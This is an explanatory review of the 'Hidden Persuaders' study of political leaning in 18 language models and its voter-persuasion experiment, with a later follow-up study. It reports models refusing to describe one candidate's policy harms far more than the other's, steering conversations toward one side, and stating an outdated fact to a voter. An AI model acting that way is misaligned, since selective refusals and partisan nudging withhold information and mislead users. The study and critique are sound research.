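# The "Hidden Persuaders" study of language models' political leaning and its effect on US voters in 2024

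## How the study tested 18 models, and what they said about Biden and Trump

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) examined whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, favour one side in a US presidential election, and whether talking to them moves voters. Yujin Potter and Dawn Song were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Shiyang Lai, Junsol Kim and James Evans were at the University of Chicago. They reported that the 18 models they tested favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that short conversations with three of the models moved voters slightly towards Biden.

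Biden and Trump were the presumptive nominees until 21 July 2024, when Biden left the race and Kamala Harris replaced him, so the main tests concern a contest that did not take place. Potter and colleagues published one version of the paper in the November 2024 proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and posted a revised version dated 11 November 2024. The main figures on the models are the same in both, but the revision uses the word "bias" less, adds a model to some later ballots, and adds an experiment on reducing the models' political leaning.

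A model has a political leaning if its answers regularly favour one party or candidate. This doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs, that its answers are wrong, or that it influences readers. A model can favour Biden in every answer without changing readers' views, and one with little or no leaning may still persuade people well when told which side to argue.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further, on examples and human ratings, to answer users as an assistant. Whoever deploys the assistant can then add a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The further training and the system prompt can both change the model's answers, so a political leaning found in one version under one set of instructions may not appear in another.

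### The simulated ballot

The first test was a mock election. Potter and colleagues asked each model to vote in the 2024 presidential election by replying with one of two permitted votes in JSON, a machine-readable format. They ran this 100 times per model and swapped the order of the names in half the runs, because models tend to favour an option based on its position. GPT-4-Turbo, the three Claude models and Solar declined to vote more than half the time. For these five, the researchers changed the prompt to set the election in "a virtual world" and removed the year, and every model then voted every time.

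Sixteen of the 18 models chose Biden in all 100 runs. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, 84 times. The totals were 1,758 votes for Biden and 42 for Trump.

The 100 runs of one model are repeated draws from a single set of probabilities, so a lopsided tally is not comparable to a landslide among 100 different voters. In this format, the result depends almost entirely on one word. After writing the opening of the JSON reply, the model must continue with either "Joe" or "Donald", and the tally estimates how likely "Joe" is. A model with a 3% chance of choosing Trump on each run would still choose Biden in all 100 runs about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), and 10,000 runs would only estimate the same probability more precisely.

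The sampling settings exaggerate the models' apparent lean a little further. One setting, temperature, controls how closely the output follows the model's top choice. At temperature T, odds of a to b between two continuations become (a/b)^(1/T). The researchers used a temperature of 1 for closed models and 0.7 for models with downloadable weights. At 0.7, odds of 19 to 1 for Biden become about 67 to 1. A sweep therefore shows which way a model leans when it has to choose, but rather little about how strongly it leans.

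The 18 models' results are also not fully independent, because Vicuna, WizardLM, MythoMax and Platypus2 all descend from Meta's Llama 2, which is on the list too. The five models that needed the "virtual world" usually declined the original request, and those refusals are arguably better evidence of how they behave with the public than the answers they gave in the "virtual world".

After Biden withdrew, the team ran three more ballots on a newer set of models. The proceedings version covers ten models, and the revision adds Grok-2 from Elon Musk's company xAI. Every model chose Harris over Trump at least 99 times out of 100. When the prompt named only the parties, ten of the eleven chose the Democrat at least 93 times. The exception, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the unnamed Republican all 100 times, though it had also chosen Harris over Trump all 100 times. Potter and colleagues call this unexpected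 and offer no explanation. Since a change of wording completely reversed one model's choice, a unanimous result in this test does not show a stable preference. In a British version, all eleven preferred Labour to the Conservatives, by margins from 100–0 down to 51–49 for Alibaba's Qwen2.

### What the models wrote about policy

Potter and colleagues acknowledge that the ballot prompt may have shaped the votes. Their second test used questions closer to those people actually ask. They took 45 topics, such as abortion and veterans, from Ballotpedia, a website that compares candidates. For each topic, they asked what each candidate's policies were, what positive impacts they had and what negative impacts they had. These 270 questions (45 topics × 2 candidates × 3 questions), each put to 18 models ten times, produced 48,600 answers.

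The researchers measured refusals and the length and sentiment of the models' answers. The automatic detector they used to flag refusals tended to flag answers about Trump too readily, so they first replaced "Biden" and "Trump" with "A" and "B".

| Measure | Question about | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refused | what the policies are | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Share refused | positive impacts | 15.8% | 21.0% |
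| Share refused | negative impacts | 35.6% | 16.9% |
| Average length, words | positive impacts | 170 | 147 |
| Average length, words | negative impacts | 144 | 165 |
| Sentiment score | what the policies are | 0.300 | 0.117 |
| Sentiment score | positive impacts | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| Sentiment score | negative impacts | −0.046 | −0.120 |

The difference between Biden and Trump is in the same direction in every row. The most striking gap is in refusals to name negative impacts of each man's policies, which were about twice as common for Biden as for Trump. The per-model figures in the appendix imply that five models (Vicuna, Qwen, Solar, Platypus2 and WizardLM) account for about 84% of that gap. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 almost never refused a question about either man. Claude Instant and Claude 2.1 refused nearly every question about negative impacts for both men, so the gap in their refusals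 appears on the other questions. Claude 2.1 declined to name positive impacts 66% of the time for Biden and 99% for Trump, and declined to say what the policies were about 1% of the time for Biden and 17% for Trump.

The pro-Biden pattern in refusals was a bit less consistent within each model than Potter and colleagues write. Vicuna declined to name positive impacts 76% of the time for Biden and about 41% for Trump, and WizardLM declined 34% of the time for Biden and 24% for Trump. Both models refused more often to assess Biden's record than Trump's, whether positively or negatively. Perhaps their training data contained less settled writing about a presidency still in progress, though the researchers did not test that.

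Refusals are short, so part of the gap in answer length comes from the gap in refusals. But GPT-4-Turbo, which refused none of the impact questions, still wrote about 17 more words on the benefits of Biden's policies than on the benefits of Trump's, and about 15 more on the harms of Trump's policies than on the harms of Biden's. The answers were roughly 300 words long, so few readers would notice these differences.

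The sentiment score is the weakest of these measures because it mixes the slant of an answer with the vocabulary of the policies. A program looks up words with positive or negative values and combines those values, mostly ignoring how the words relate to each other in a sentence. An accurate sentence about a travel ban or a trade war can score badly because of "ban" and "war", while an equally dry sentence about protecting or expanding health care scores well. The widest sentiment gap appears on the question of what the policies are, where a model has the least reason to evaluate anything, which suggests that vocabulary contributes to the gap.

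The researchers also ran a check that did not rely on the word list. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other, and measured where each answer fell between opposites such as foolish and wise, or cruel and kind. By this measure, answers about Biden were more favourable on every topic except charter schools and vouchers. Embeddings carry associations of their own, so this is only supporting evidence.

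The tiny p-values overstate the strength of the evidence, because ten answers from one model to the same question largely repeat each other. The result is convincing because the same direction recurs across topics and across measures with different flaws.

### Before and after instruction tuning

The study could compare three of the models with their base versions because the developers had released both. Mixtral's base model chose Biden 47 times and Trump 53 times, while its tuned version chose Biden all 100 times. Llama 3's base model chose Biden 85 times and its tuned version 100 times. Both versions of Qwen 1.5 chose Biden all 100 times. On the policy questions, tuning widened the sentiment gap in Biden's favour from 0.127 to 0.184 for plain questions, from 0.070 to 0.159 for questions about positive impacts, and from 0.012 to 0.117 for questions about negative impacts.

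The base-model votes are hard to interpret. A base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions, so a near-even split may reflect confusion as easily as political balance. All 15 of the Llama 3 base model's votes for Trump came from the 50 runs that listed Trump first. The policy answers are better evidence that tuning strengthens the leaning, though the doubts about word lists still apply.

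Potter and colleagues could not determine which part of the tuning is responsible. Developers train models for several goals at once, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. In the proceedings version, they cite work by Suyash Fulay and others, who found that models trained on truthfulness datasets moved to the left. If that is part of the cause, some of the leaning is a by-product of training for truthfulness, which is not a political goal.

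### How the finding has held up

The models of early 2024 are long out of date. For the August 2026 version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They also compared the models with people, a comparison the mock election lacked, and ran a separate experiment on persuasion.

The study compared the models with respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey in which about 60,000 Americans answered 46 policy questions. The researchers asked the models the same questions, telling each to pretend to be a US voter. They then placed people and models on one scale using principal component analysis, which finds the single line along which answers vary most. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. Every model on the scale fell on the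 Democratic side. GPT-4o and several others were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

When Aldahoul and colleagues had the same models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, however, most came out as moderates, between the two parties. The researchers think the votes scattered because the partisan direction of a bill is rarely obvious from its text. The moderation therefore looks more like a failure to recognise which party a bill favoured than a considered position between the parties. The voter scale also averages over differences between issues. For example, Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing.

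To test whether the instruction to pretend was producing these results, Aldahoul and colleagues reworded it several ways and also removed it. They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.7 with the instruction removed and about 0.6 when the prompt asked the model to answer "as an LLM". Those averages cover 33 models. The other ten gave too few usable answers under at least one wording, so the check applies only to models that will take sides when asked.

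A better test gave the same result as the 2024 comparison of base and tuned models. Aldahoul and colleagues used Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and ran each version five times under both orders of the answer options. They dropped a fourth family because its base model always picked the first option. The base models mostly sat near the political centre, though Llama's was already on the Democratic side in the 2022 questions. All three tuned versions moved left and ended near the average strong Democrat. The base models scored near the centre because they gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so tuning seems to have made the positions more consistent as well as more liberal. With the three pairs from 2024, the result now holds across six pairs, but this is a small sample of only open-weight models, several from related families.

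Aldahoul and colleagues also tested models on questions people had actually asked chatbots, rather than survey questions and mock ballots. They took a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, kept those from American users, and found that 3.5% were political. They then put the users' questions to five newer models and had three other language models classify each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral by majority vote. Across 883 conversations, 64% to 81% of answers were classified as neutral, depending on the model. For every model, the share classified as liberal was larger than the share classified as conservative, by 6 to 24 percentage points.

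The judges' ratings are not very reliable. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged a kappa of only 0.38. The paper describes the judges' laboratories as separate, but the judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, whose models were also being judged. Even so, the ratings differ greatly from the ballots. A model that picks the Democrat 100 times out of 100 when it must pick someone may well give neutral answers to most of the political questions it actually receives.

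### Whether a leaning is a fault

Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" because bias means distance from a true value, and nobody has defined the neutral point from which to measure. There is still a practical case for neutrality. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal has not chosen a partisan source and may not know that the answer favors one side, whereas readers of a partisan newspaper usually know its politics.

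The case for accuracy starts with factual questions. Potter and Song, writing with David Rand and Yejin Choi in the ICLR Blogposts essay *LLMs' Potential Influences on Our Democracy*, ask whether a model should report the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change or give both sides equal room for balance. If one party's positions are closer to the evidence on some issue, an accurate model will appear to lean towards that party. They add that neutrality may be unattainable if it means an answer that both sides regard as unbiased. They also see problems with models that represent many viewpoints. A model that mirrors the population would amplify popular errors, and a choice of partisan models would let people confirm what they already think.

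The accuracy argument works well for climate science, but it covers less of the 2024 findings than it might seem to. No body of evidence settles who should be president, so accuracy cannot justify a model's vote. It also doesn't justify the refusals, because Biden's policies had drawbacks that a model could have described accurately. A model that describes the harms of one candidate's policies but declines to describe those of the other's is withholding information. To be neutral in this respect, a model should be equally willing to answer when the candidates' names are swapped.

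In the revised version, Potter and colleagues tried to reduce the leaning in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used representation engineering, a technique that changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They gave the models 530 prompts to respond as either a political independent or a typical Democrat, recorded the activations, and used principal component analysis to find the direction that separated the two roles. Then, while the model generated new answers, they pushed its activations towards the independent end in a few layers. They chose the layers and the strength of the push by reading sample outputs.

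In the published examples, the altered models answer differently. Asked whether to raise taxes on the rich to provide for the poor, both original models agreed and both altered ones answered "Neither". The smaller model had declined to list positive impacts of Trump's immigration enforcement, but listed some after the change. It also added negative impacts that the question had not asked for, and did the same for Biden. This is more even-handed but less responsive to the question. Since the researchers contrasted independents only with Democrats, not Republicans, the direction they found may partly reflect a general reluctance to commit. The examples are not enough to tell, because Potter and colleagues did not count how often the change worked or test whether the altered models got worse at other tasks.

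## The experiment with 935 voters

In an experiment with 935 registered US voters in May and June 2024, Potter and colleagues tested whether a language model's political leaning could influence voters. Of the participants, 695 discussed Biden and Trump with a model, while a control group of 240 wrote about politics without one.

The researchers recruited participants on Connect, CloudResearch's online survey platform, with quotas of 30% Republicans, 30% Democrats and 40% independents, and equal numbers of men and women. They based the party quotas on Pew Research Center's *Political Independents*, which put the American public in 2018 at 26% Republican, 31% Democratic and 38% independent. Pew also found that 81% of independents lean towards one of the parties and that only 7% of the public lean towards neither, so a sample with 40% independents can have far fewer undecided voters. Among the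 695 people who talked to a model, 317 initially preferred Biden, 312 preferred Trump and 66 had no preference.

### A participant's session

Each session began with a writing test to check that participants would write properly. They wrote two or three sentences about their favourite film, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family as one used in the experiment, assessed the writing in real time. Participants then answered survey questions about how closely they followed political news, how often they talked about politics, which party they identified with and how they felt about AI.

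For the main question, participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump. Giving all 100 to one candidate meant complete support for him over the other, and giving 50 to each meant no preference. A participant's Biden-leaning percentage is the number of points they gave Biden. Participants also rated their feelings towards each candidate from 0 (cold) to 10 (warm).

Next, participants explained in writing why they preferred their candidate, knowing that the AI would receive their answer. They then had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assigned at random. Afterwards, they again divided the 100 points and rated both candidates, and they also answered questions about the conversation and AI.

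The control group answered the same political questions before and after five writing tasks. The first task was the same explanation of their preference. In each of the other four, they were asked to write at least two sentences about their thoughts on the two candidates' policies in one area: the economy, health care, immigration, or foreign affairs and national security. The researchers added this group because writing about politics might change people's answers even without a model. One participant had reported becoming more confident in their position by writing down their thoughts.

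The treated sessions took place on 17–19 May and 21 June. The control sessions were mostly on 6–7 June, with the last 50 on 21 June. From 1,000 submissions, the researchers removed 65 for problems such as repeated attempts, technical failures and suspected bots. Seventeen people dropped out during the conversations and two during the writing tasks, but the dropout rates did not differ significantly. The groups were similar on everything the researchers compared except earlier use of ChatGPT, which was more common in the GPT-4 group than in the control group. Adjusting for it barely changed the results.

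### The hidden instructions

All three models received the same system prompt, which instructed them to "lead the discussion insightfully" and keep it on a subjective comparison of Biden and Trump. They had to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the two men's policies in every reply, without revealing this instruction.

The prompt required the models to give personal opinions in every reply, but it didn't name a side or ask them to persuade. Potter and colleagues thought that opinions would make the discussion more engaging and less one-sided. In the later ICLR Blogposts essay, Potter, Song and their co-authors described the models as simply commenting on policies "without any persuasive intent". That is fair in that the prompt didn't ask for persuasion, but it leaves out the requirement to give opinions.

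### How the models leaned in conversation

The researchers measured the slant of the conversations by having Claude 3 Opus rate the models' text from −1 (supports Biden) to 1 (supports Trump). They had also tried GPT-4, which often got the direction backwards, and a method based on word embeddings, which was less accurate. By Claude 3's ratings, all three models favoured Biden whichever candidate the participant supported, and more strongly with his own supporters. Llama 3 leaned furthest towards Biden and GPT-4 least.

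The validation of these ratings is weaker than it looks. Potter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.943 between Claude 3's scores and participants' support for Trump, but those scores were for what the participants wrote, not what the models wrote. The participants had just explained which candidate they preferred and why, so their side was easy to identify. A high correlation there doesn't show that Claude 3 can measure the slant of a long reply that praises and criticises both men. Claude 3 also rated its own conversations alongside those of the other two models, and the researchers acknowledge that its leaning could affect the scores. However, when they read through the conversations themselves, their impression matched its ranking of the models.

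Sample conversations in the revised version of the paper show a difference in tone between Llama 3 and GPT-4. One Biden supporter told Llama 3 she hadn't realised that the United States had left the Paris Agreement on climate change. Llama 3 replied that Trump's decision to withdraw was "a huge mistake", praised Biden's "commitment to rejoining", and called Trump's environmental record disastrous. GPT-4 was much milder with a Trump supporter who blamed Biden's immigration policy for homeless camps in their city. It answered that "both approaches have their merits and drawbacks" and asked what a middle ground might look like. Some of this difference may be because the two participants supported different candidates.

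Llama 3's answer was also out of date. The United States had rejoined the Paris Agreement in February 2021, more than three years before the experiment, but the reply would have left the participant thinking it was still outside. The proceedings version of the paper notes that the models often told participants things they hadn't known, and suggests this as one possible reason why people moved, though in this case some of the new information was wrong.

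The models also differed in the subjects they raised. The researchers used a program to group the text by topic, then labelled the eight most common groups by hand. They judged that climate, the pandemic, health care and education generally suited Biden, while immigration, the media, Afghanistan and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict suited Trump. A model can therefore help one candidate through its choice of subject, even if each answer is balanced. Llama 3 talked mostly about the subjects that suited Biden. Across the three models, the pandemic and health care came up more often with Trump supporters than with Biden supporters.

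### How far participants moved

Among the people who talked to a model, the mean Biden-leaning percentage rose from 50.8 to 52.4. To compare them with the control group, Potter and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the form:

final percentage = a + b × starting percentage + effect of the assigned model

The control group had no model. Each model's control-adjusted effect is the difference in final Biden-leaning percentage between its group and the control group, for people who started with the same percentage.

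| Model | Control-adjusted effect, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 3.7 |

None of the intervals includes zero, though two come close. The three effects average about 1.9 points, slightly more than the raw rise of 1.6, which implies that the control group moved slightly towards Trump. GPT-4 had the largest effect despite leaning least towards Biden, but the ranking is weak evidence that the models' effects differ, because the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 is 0.8 points and the standard error of such a gap is about 0.7 with groups of this size.

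The movement was uneven across starting preferences, as the mean Biden-leaning percentages before and after the conversation show.

| Starting preference | All models | Claude 3 | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 8.1 → 10.6 | 9.1 → 12.6 | 6.8 → 7.6 | 8.2 → 11.5 |
| Neutral | 50.0 → 54.2 | 50.0 → 52.6 | 50.0 → 57.0 | no significant change |
| Biden | 93.1 → 93.1 | 93.9 → 93.0 | no significant change | no significant change |

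Neutral participants moved furthest on average, but there were so few of them that Trump supporters account for about three quarters of the total shift. Biden supporters had little room to move further towards him, since 253 of the 317 started in the most extreme band of the scale. Of the 312 Trump supporters, 225 started in the most extreme band at the opposite end. Careless answering doesn't explain the shift well. It would have pulled both groups towards the middle, since people at either end can only move inwards, but only the Trump supporters moved that way on average.

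The results for individual models within each camp are less reliable. Only about 22 neutral participants talked to each model, and several of the p-values match one-sided tests, which count movement in one direction only. With two-sided tests, the p-value is about 0.08 for the change among Trump supporters who talked to Llama 3 and about 0.09 for the change among neutral participants who talked to Claude 3, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the control-adjusted effects are already two-sided.

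The researchers also split the participants by interest in politics and by attitude to AI. People who followed political news moved 1.4 points towards Biden, and those who didn't moved 2.1. People who were more excited than concerned about AI moved 2.6 points, and those who distrusted it moved 1.0. They tested whether each group had moved, but didn't report testing whether the groups differed from each other.

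Biden's average favourability rating rose from 3.64 to 3.92 on the 10-point scale and Trump's from 3.73 to 3.85, while neither changed significantly in the control group. Potter and colleagues suggest that this was because the models said positive things about both men. The conversations seem to have improved participants' opinion of Biden more than they damaged their opinion of Trump, if they damaged it at all.

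### From points to votes

The best-known result of the study is that the vote margin widened from 0.7% to 4.6%. To calculate it, the researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter, and people at exactly 50 as neutral. Before the conversations there were 317 Biden voters, 312 Trump voters and 66 neutral participants. Afterwards there were 333, 301 and 61. The margin is the difference between the two candidates' votes as a share of all 695 participants:

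- Before: (317 − 312) / 695 = 5 / 695 ≈ 0.7%
- After: (333 − 301) / 695 = 32 / 695 ≈ 4.6%

Biden's lead therefore grew by 27 votes, and only 36 people changed category.

| Change | People | Effect on Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to Biden | 16 | +16 |
| Neutral to Trump | 2 | −2 |
| Trump to neutral | 8 | +8 |
| Trump to Biden | 5 | +10 |
| Biden to neutral | 5 | −5 |
| Total | 36 | +27 |

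Someone who switches from Trump to Biden adds two votes to Biden's lead, because Trump loses a vote and Biden gains one. Neutral participants added 14 votes to Biden's lead, Trump supporters added 18, and Biden supporters took away 5.

The two versions of the paper describe these changes differently, using the same underlying data. The proceedings version gives margin shifts of 5.8% among Trump supporters (18 of 312) and 21.2% among neutral participants (14 of 66). The revision gives the share of people who moved towards Biden, which is 4.2% of Trump supporters (13 of 312) and about 24% of neutral participants (16 of 66).

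Most of the difference between the 3.9-point change in the margin and the 1.6-point change in the mean is arithmetic. Each point Biden gains is taken from Trump, so the gap between them changes by two points. When Biden's mean rises from 50.8 to 52.4, the gap between the candidates' average points grows from 1.6 (50.8 − 49.2) to 4.8 (52.4 − 47.6), and this change of 3.2 is the one to compare with 3.9.

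The rest of the difference arises because the margin depends only on which side of 50 each person is on. One participant went from giving Trump 100 points to giving him 60, which added 40 points to Biden's total but nothing to his lead in votes. A neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 points for Biden would have added one point and one vote.

Since weak supporters may not vote, the revised version also recalculates the margin with them counted as neutral. The margin goes from 0.3% to 3.7% when everyone between 40 and 60 points is neutral, and from 0.7% to 4.0% when the neutral band is 30 to 70. The shift is similar with either band, but few people account for it. The 36 changes of category imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 5.9 points. Unlike the control-adjusted effects, the shift is a simple before-and-after comparison among people who talked to a model.

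The revision also calculates, more speculatively, that the margin would move from −0.4% to 6.8% if Biden supporters and neutral voters talked only to Llama 3 and Trump supporters only to GPT-4. The idea is that a campaign could use a strongly pro-Biden model for people who are open to him and a milder one for his opponents. The evidence for this is thin. Among neutral participants, more pro-Biden replies were associated with larger shifts towards Biden, but the relationship was not significant among supporters of either candidate. The researchers also chose the pairing after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

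### Who changed and what they thought of the conversation

Based on the counts in the appendix, about 560 of the 695 participants divided their points the same way before and after. The average shift of 1.6 points is the net result of much larger changes among the other 135 or so.

Among Trump supporters, 58 reduced their support for him, from an average of 84.4 points to 68.0, and 15 increased it, from 72.4 to 82.8. The abstract of the proceedings version puts the first group at "about 20%" of Trump supporters (the exact figure is 19%), but most of the 58 still preferred Trump at the end. One participant went from full support for Trump to full support for Biden, which added 100/695, or about 0.14 points, to the overall mean shift, nearly a tenth of the total.

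Among Biden supporters, 21 became more favourable to him, by an average of 12 points, and 23 became less favourable, by an average of 11. Only four of those 23 had talked to Llama 3. Some who became less favourable to Biden mentioned good points about Trump from the model's replies, which one participant called "semi-valid".

Trump supporters whose support weakened often praised the model's arguments. One wrote that it "brought up some great points about how Biden handles the presidency". Another liked that the model had also criticised Biden's record on the economy and immigration, and thought it "wasn't biased". Those whose support for Trump held steady or grew were more likely to complain about the model's politics. One wrote, "Your AI sounded like a democrat". Forty-two Biden supporters and six Trump supporters said the model had agreed with them most of the time. These comments show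 how people experienced the conversations, but people often misjudge what changed their minds.

Participants' opinions of AI changed along with their opinions of the candidates. Those who shifted towards Biden tended to rate the conversation more highly than their usual political discussions. The man who cut his support for Trump from 100 points to 60 called it "hands down the best one I have had talking to anyone about politics". Potter and colleagues suggest that such enthusiasm might lead people to seek out longer conversations, which could have larger effects, but they didn't test this.

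Of the 58 Trump supporters whose support weakened, only two came to view AI less favourably. The researchers contrast them with 32 Trump supporters who kept or increased their support and came to view AI less favourably. But 254 Trump supporters kept or increased their support, so the 32 are about 13% of that group, compared with 3% of those whose support weakened. Even GPT-4, the model that leaned least towards Biden, angered one participant, who wondered why companies were releasing models so incapable of "hiding their biases".

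## What the voter experiment can and cannot show

People who talked to a model ended about 1.9 points closer to Biden than people in the control group who had started with the same preference. To conclude that chatbots' political leanings move voters in everyday use, researchers would also have to show that the models behaved much as they do with the public, that the models' leaning caused the shift, and that the shift lasts until people vote.

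Potter and colleagues raise several of these problems themselves, including the single prompt, the lack of a follow-up and the unknown cause. The objections below about session dates, one-sided tests and the missing control-group margin come from details in the paper and its appendices, not from a published critique.

### Whether the models behaved as usual

The system prompt didn't steer the models toward either candidate, but it required them to give their own opinion of Biden's and Trump's policies in every reply, which assistants don't usually do when discussing elections. Two of the three models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had declined more than half the time when the researchers first asked them to vote in the mock election. Under the new prompt, Claude 3 told a participant who found Biden too passive that Trump's family separations at the border were "a moral stain on the country".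 It probably wouldn't have offered that judgment in reply to an ordinary question about immigration policy.

The best defence of the experiment is that its prompt treated the candidates alike, so the tilt towards Biden came from the models. A company that told its chatbot to be frank and opinionated, with no political aim, might get the same tilt. That is useful to know, but Potter and colleagues go further and ask what companies should do about models that shift opinions through "routine, non-malicious interactions". The interactions in the experiment were hardly routine, because the researchers recruited people to spend five exchanges comparing two candidates and gave the model each person's preference and reasons before it wrote anything.

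The researchers tried only one prompt. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that a different prompt might strengthen, weaken or reverse the shift. Later experiments have tested unsteered models without the requirement to give opinions.

### When the sessions took place

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the three models, but they don't describe randomly assigning people to either talk to a model or write. The submission numbers show that these two groups mostly took part at different times.

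| Dates in 2024 | Talked to a model | Wrote without a model |
|---|---|---|
| 17–19 May | 300 | 0 |
| 6–7 June | 0 | 200 |
| 21 June | 450 | 50 |

A New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felonies on 30 May, between the first two batches. Comparing only participants from 21 June would avoid mixing people who took part before and after the verdict, but it would leave a very small control group of 50 people. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, the 95% interval would extend about 2.2 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the effect itself.

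The timing probably matters less than it first appears. Participants gave their starting and final percentages in the same session, so if the verdict had already lowered a person's support for Trump, the starting percentage would reflect that. The groups' average starting percentages were also similar (p = 0.84), as were their ratings of Biden (p = 0.80) and Trump (p = 0.87). Of 22 comparisons, one showed a significant difference, on earlier use of ChatGPT, which is about what chance would produce.

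The control group also barely moved. Most of the 1.9-point effect comes from the 1.6-point rise among people who talked to a model, and that rise does not depend on the choice of control group. Timing could explain the rise only if people who merely wrote about politics in May would have drifted well over a point towards Biden within one session, and there is no obvious reason why they would have, since people doing the same thing in June did not.

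Still, Potter and colleagues overstate how closely the control and treatment conditions matched when they write in the proceedings version that they collected the control data "under the same conditions" apart from the intervention. They removed that sentence in the revision.

### Whether the leaning caused the shift

The control group helps rule out the possibility that participants changed their answers because they were asked the same question twice or because they put their thoughts in writing. It can't isolate the effect of the models' leaning, because a conversation differs from a writing task in many other ways. The models supplied facts, answered objections and raised subjects that participants hadn't brought up. A better comparison would have been an equally long conversation with a model that gave a balanced account, or with one that leaned towards Trump.

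Potter and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether the models' political leaning causes their influence on voters. In the proceedings version, they leave that question to further studies. In the ICLR Blogposts essay, Potter, Song and their co-authors name helpfulness and engagement style as other possible causes.

The revision adds some evidence on the question by correlating the slant of the replies each participant received with the change in that person's Biden-leaning percentage. Among the 66 neutral participants, the correlation was −0.37 (p = 0.002). The minus sign means that more pro-Biden replies went with larger shifts towards Biden. Squaring the correlation shows that slant statistically accounts for about 14% of the variation in these shifts.

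The pattern among neutral participants does not extend to Trump supporters, who account for most of the total shift. Their correlation was +0.05 (p = 0.39), slightly in the opposite direction. With 312 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.16, so a relationship like the one among neutral participants is unlikely. Errors in Claude 3's slant ratings could hide a weak relationship, though the same ratings were accurate enough to detect a relationship in a much smaller group.

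Even among neutral participants, a shift towards Biden may have caused pro-Biden replies rather than resulted from them, because the models favoured Biden more strongly with people who already supported him. Comparing the randomly assigned models avoids this problem. Among neutral participants, Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, had the largest effect. But those groups were very small, and across all participants GPT-4, the least pro-Biden model, had the largest control-adjusted effect.

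Three models are too few to test whether a mild slant works better on opponents because a strong one puts them off. Trump supporters' complaints about the models' politics fit that explanation, but it attributes movement among neutral voters to a strong slant and movement among Trump supporters to a weak one, so it could fit many different results.

Another possible explanation, mentioned only in the proceedings version, is that participants simply learned new information. If Trump supporters knew less about Biden's policies than about Trump's, even a balanced briefing might have improved their opinion of Biden. The small rise in both men's favourability ratings is compatible with this.

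### Chance and unreliable answers

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing three models gives three chances of a false positive, so a Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next smallest by two. The corrected values are 0.003 for GPT-4, 0.026 for Claude 3 and 0.030 for Llama 3, all still below 0.05. However, the one participant who switched completely from Trump to Biden had an outsized influence, adding about 0.4 points to the average for whichever model they talked to.

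The subgroup results are less reliable, partly because of the one-sided tests. The shift among people who distrusted AI also loses significance under a two-sided test, as its p-value rises from 0.036 to about 0.07. The researchers seem to mix one-sided and two-sided tests within a single comparison. Among neutral participants, the p-values for Claude 3 and Llama 3 match one-sided tests, but the non-significant p-value for GPT-4 matches a two-sided test.

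One-sided tests are legitimate if researchers fix the expected direction in advance. Potter and colleagues mention preregistration only for the target sample, and write that they were unsure beforehand whether the models would lean consistently towards Biden in conversation.

Regression to the mean is another concern, because people who give an extreme answer partly by accident tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Like careless answering, this should have made both groups' answers less extreme, but only 7% of Biden supporters moved away from their candidate, compared with 19% of Trump supporters. The most extreme band lost 19 Trump supporters and only three Biden supporters.

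This check isn't perfect, because agreement from a pro-Biden model may have kept some Biden supporters from shifting. The control group would provide a better check, but the researchers report neither how far each camp in it moved nor its final vote margin. It started with 114 Biden supporters, 99 Trump supporters and 27 neutral people, a margin of 6.3%, compared with 0.7% among those who talked to a model. Without the control group's final count, readers can't adjust the rise from 0.7% to 4.6% for any change in that group. The control group's average moved slightly towards Trump, so a similar rise there seems unlikely.

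Participants also knew that researchers were watching. Being asked the same question before and after talking to an AI may have suggested that they were supposed to change their answer. Potter and colleagues acknowledge observer bias in both versions of the paper, and in the proceedings they reply that the control group was observed too. This only partly answers the concern, because people in the control group had no conversation partner to agree with. It is more reassuring that about 560 of the 695 people who talked to a model didn't change their answer at all.

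### Comparison with political campaigns

In both versions, the researchers describe the effect as stronger than those in many studies of political campaigns. One study they cite is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). In it, Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in general elections is zero.

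Almost any shift looks large compared with zero, but the settings are very different. Field experiments test campaigning on people going about their lives, who can throw away a leaflet or close the door. Participants in "Hidden Persuaders" had to complete five exchanges with a language model and reported their preference straight afterwards. The paper also cites research showing that campaign persuasion fades over time and weakens as election day approaches.

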